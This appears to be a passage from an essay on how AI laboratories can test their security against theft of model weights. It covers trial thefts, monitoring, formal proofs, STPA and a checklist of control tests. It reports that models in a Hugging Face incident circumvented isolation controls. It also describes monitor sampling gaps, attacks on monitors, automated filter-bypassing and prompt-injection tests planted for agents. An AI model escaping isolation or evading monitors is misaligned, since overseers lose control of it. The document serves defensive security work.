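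Audits miss anything that isn't on the auditor's list, as well as controls that are switched on but don't work. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in the Hugging Face incident the company's models "circumvented controls intended to isolate them", though an auditor could have marked those controls as present beforehand.

### Trial thefts

To test the controls together, the laboratory can create a 1,000 GB file of random numbers, label it as the next model, and hire a team to steal it. Based on RAND's attacker classes, a test of SL3 would give ten experienced people several months and up to $1 million.

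A successful theft is very strong evidence, because it identifies a route that works. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, notes that the attempt was part of a bug-hunting programme. SL3 should stop a much larger operation than three people. But getting into a company's systems doesn't necessarily mean getting its weights, so a break-in of this kind doesn't settle what security level the weight storage has reached.

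A failed theft tells the laboratory much less. If *k* independent teams try and all fail, the true success rate for such teams could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

If three expert teams try to break in and all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on such a team's chance of success is still 63%. After ten failures, the bound is 26%. The laboratory would need 59 failures in a row to bring it down to 5%, and few companies will pay for that many expert attempts.

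Hired attackers also follow rules that spies don't, so they can't threaten an engineer's family, tamper with chips at the factory or take a job and wait five years. The laboratory could get around some of these limits by giving the team access at the start, such as a specialist's laptop, a technician's badge or full control of one inference server, and measuring how far they get. This assumes that someone can be bribed rather than testing whether that's possible.

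Software may make repeated tests affordable. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic reports that it built an automated attacker and compared it with people competing for rewards to get past its bioweapon filters. The software matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filters. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human competitions took weeks or months. Stealing weights from a defended network, however, involves many more steps than getting past a filter. Repeated runs of one program also miss the same weaknesses, so 59 failed runs would be weaker evidence of security than failed attempts by 59 independent teams. The main benefit is that the laboratory could test again after every significant change.

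### Continuous measurement

A trial theft tests the system only as it was that month, so the same facts should also be measured continuously. This works best when the measurement covers everything. Anthropic now signs all its internal token traffic to detect tampering, and this has caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". The company has also built a prototype that checks whether answers on its live service come from a particular set of weights.

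Sampling considerably weakens measurement. One of Anthropic's monitors examined 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools. ai.rud.is reports that the cyber incidents behind the company's raised risk rating all occurred in that other traffic. If an agent makes ten suspicious requests and the monitor samples each one independently, the chance of examining at least one is 94% at the 25% rate and 2% at the 0.2% rate.

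A monitor can also fail silently. If it raises no alarms, there may have been no attacks, or a sensor may be disconnected. The only way to tell is to plant harmless events that should trigger an alarm. Testers should also attack the monitor itself. A METR employee spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic in February and March 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

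### Proof of small components

A formal proof, the kind RAND wants for its inference centres, doesn't depend on which attacks the testers thought of. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) is a discussion page about a June 2026 RAND study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure AI infrastructure.

Few companies use such proofs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives three reasons: the tools are often missing, using them is costly, and people may not adopt the verified program. Older programming languages may lack even a precise mathematical definition of what their statements mean, which a proof requires.

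AI could reduce the cost, and RAND has funded a direct trial of this. In Galois' *High Voltage*, the company and Math, Inc. set out to verify, with AI assistance, about 1,200 lines of Linux code that perform the opening handshake of WireGuard, a widely used VPN. They aim to produce a computer-checked proof that the code follows its specification and handles memory safely, faster than would be feasible by hand. The test is well chosen because the code is already in use, which removes the third obstacle.

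Twelve hundred lines is about the right size for the laboratory's most critical programs, such as the one that counts outgoing bytes or the part of the key service that decides whether to release a key, but the software that trains a model is far larger. Even if the laboratory proved that the counter never lets more than 2 GB a day through a cable, it could still lose the weights through a second cable that nobody recorded.

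### Finding the right things to test

All five kinds of evidence depend on someone first thinking of a question to test. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method for generating those questions. It treats a disaster as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. In Hardy's example, the access check was correct, but the compiler still destroyed the billing records.

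An analyst using STPA works in four steps:

1. List the losses the owner can't accept.
2. Draw the controllers, whether people or software, with the orders each gives and the information it gets back.
3. For each order, ask what happens if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or lets it last too long.
4. Work out how each of these could come about, and write a rule that prevents it.

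Applied to the laboratory's key service, whose main order is to release the key to a server, the third and fourth steps might produce this:

| Failure | Example | Rule to test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No release | A whole site restarts and no server can load the model | A second key service takes over within five minutes |
| Wrong release | A forged server gets the key | Only chips on the laboratory's list may receive it |
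| Wrong time | The service sends the key before it has checked the firmware version | Every check finishes first |
| Lasts too long | A server leaves for repair with the key in its memory | Staff clear the server and strike it off the list before it leaves |

The first row is about keeping the service running, which a list of attacks on the weights might have left out.

Comer and Young used STPA to design a data centre that could resist attack by a state. They contrasted it with the usual approach, which starts from threats and then adds technical controls. After pruning the process, they defined how each controller should behave and what constraints it needed, then repeated the cycle. Thinking of the data centre as a factory let them settle the main trade-offs before committing to an architecture. The benefits they list for executives include doing two months' work in two days.

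They also admit that the results are accurate only if subject experts take part, and that departing far from the standard process requires a facilitator. Their evidence is the designers' experience, and no second team worked on the same problem using ordinary methods for comparison. STPA also analyses a design on paper, so the rules it produces still need testing on the finished building.

### The December 2026 ratings

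On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report, and the many other outlets that carried the story add no independent support because they retold the same article.

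Anthropic's objection is fair, but it matters more for some conclusions than others. An outsider can read policies, interview former employees and look for machines exposed to the Internet. If they find that one measure required for a level is missing, the company is below that level, whatever its internal systems look like. But outside evidence cannot establish that every required measure is present and working. It can therefore support a rating of "below SL4" fairly well, but a rating of "at SL3" only weakly.

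Anthropic largely agrees with its critics on the first of these. Its August report excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers with chains of previously unknown flaws from its scope, while SL4 is meant to stop most operations by states. Excluding those insiders even makes "just below SL3" plausible, since SL3 covers some dishonest insiders. Anthropic could reply that the insiders it excludes are more capable than those SL3 covers, and an outsider would have trouble proving otherwise.

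EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that the level describes the laboratories, not their models. A single level for a whole company can hide large differences in how well each model is protected. If nine of the invented laboratory's ten sites met SL3 and the tenth met only SL2, the released weights would have SL2 protection, because every site holds them. The next model, which is isolated, might be much safer.

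OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to improve their security. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. In May Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, though without matching physical protection, mostly to measure how much productivity would fall. It also planned to run some inference in isolated environments soon. It aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic writes that security depends on the weakest link, so the value of this work will depend heavily on which improvements remain unfinished.

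Rosen proposes the familiar remedies of isolation, tighter control of suppliers and fewer staff with access. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these could slow model development. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the laboratories could do much more and should "be required to".

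### Which standards are binding

At present hardly anything requires a company to reach a particular level. The detailed documents are voluntary and the binding ones are general.

| Document | Status | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAND's five levels | Published in 2024 | None; a research framework |
| SL5 standard | Draft 0.1, March 2026 | None |
| NIST's guide to AI data centres | Draft; comments closed in September 2026 | Guidance |
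| NIST's controls for high-performance computing | Final, May 2026 | Guidance for private companies |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | In force | The company's own promise, which it can change |
| EU AI Act | Law since 2024 | Requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, but sets no RAND level |
| California's SB 53 | Passed in 2025 | Requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights |

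OpenAI asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that developers answer to a government agency with power to act on their test results. Meanwhile, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to have their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. Such a body could write detailed rules faster than a legislature, but its members would be setting the standards for their own systems.

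A binding rule also needs an inspector who can tell whether a company is complying. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security experts between April and July 2026. A key finding, according to Cybersecurity Dive, was that the US government can't verify the laboratories' claims. RAND has studied how regulators enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, as possible models for AI. Until AI has something similar, the best substitute is probably an outside evaluator who works on site at the company and has the right to publish.

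### A checklist for the laboratory

The laboratory can test its controls without waiting for a regulator. The table lists a test, a passing result and a warning sign for each main control. The numbers are starting points chosen for this laboratory, not an accepted standard.

| Control | Test | Pass | Sign of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of weight copies | Search all storage for files that resemble weights | No unlisted copy | A checkpoint with no owner or deletion date |
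| Air gap around the next model | Trace every cable and scan for radio signals | No path to an outside network | A cable missing from the plans |
| Egress limit | Send random data from a test server at each site | Cut-off at 2 GB a day per copy, at all ten sites | Two independent counters disagree |
| Checking of answers | Hide data in 1% of a test server's answers | An alarm the same day in 20 of 20 trials | Staff ignore alarms after software updates |
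| Attestation | Count the cloud servers that hold weights, then request the key from altered ones | 100% attested; no key in 100 varied attempts | A growing list of exceptions |
| Key releases | Match each release to a planned restart | Every one of about 34 a day | A release with no restart |
| Sign-in | Give testers a specialist's real password | No access; an alert within five minutes | The attempt is missing from the log |
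| Revocation | Cancel a test account while its job is running | All access ends within ten minutes | One cloud site still accepts the old token |
| Two-person approval | Mix improper requests with real ones | Colleagues refuse 19 of 20 | Typical approvals take seconds |
| Agent permissions | Plant hostile instructions in files that agents read | No forbidden action in 3,000 varied attempts | Agents run under their users' accounts |
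| Management network | Try to reach a server's controller from a training job | No controller answers | An emergency account that nobody closed |
| Sealed test environments | Try outside addresses before every test | None answers | Staff skip the check when a test is urgent |
| Monitoring | Plant 100 suspicious but harmless events | Staff notice 95 within an hour | A sensor that has never raised an alarm |
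| Containment | Announce a stolen API key without warning | The key is dead within 90 minutes | Nobody on duty has authority to cancel it |

Some of these scores have to be perfect. The six cloud sites run 240 copies of the model, so if each copy has its own server, attesting 99% of the servers leaves two or three that could leak the weights. Approval can tolerate an occasional mistake, because the request still has to pass other checks and the data can't leave the enclave quickly.

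The 90 minutes for containment matches Anthropic's response time for the stolen key in April 2026. That time was counted from when the company learned of the theft, so the laboratory should also record how long each planted theft goes unnoticed. The ten minutes for revocation assumes that tokens expire after ten minutes. If accounts re-authenticate only every hour, as Anthropic's powerful cloud accounts do, someone has to be able to end a session early.

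Whoever runs a system shouldn't be the only one to test it. A team that knows the test will learn to pass it, for instance by watching only the server that always sends the random data. The laboratory should vary the servers, times and methods used in its tests, and let an outside evaluator choose some of them.

The laboratory should also decide beforehand how it will respond to each kind of failure. If a site releases a key to an altered server, the site should get no more keys until someone has found out why, even if customers have to wait. A slow revocation at one site can probably be fixed within the week while the service keeps running. An unlisted copy of the weights is the worst of these failures, because the laboratory then has to find out who could have read it and for how long, and the logs may not go back far enough.
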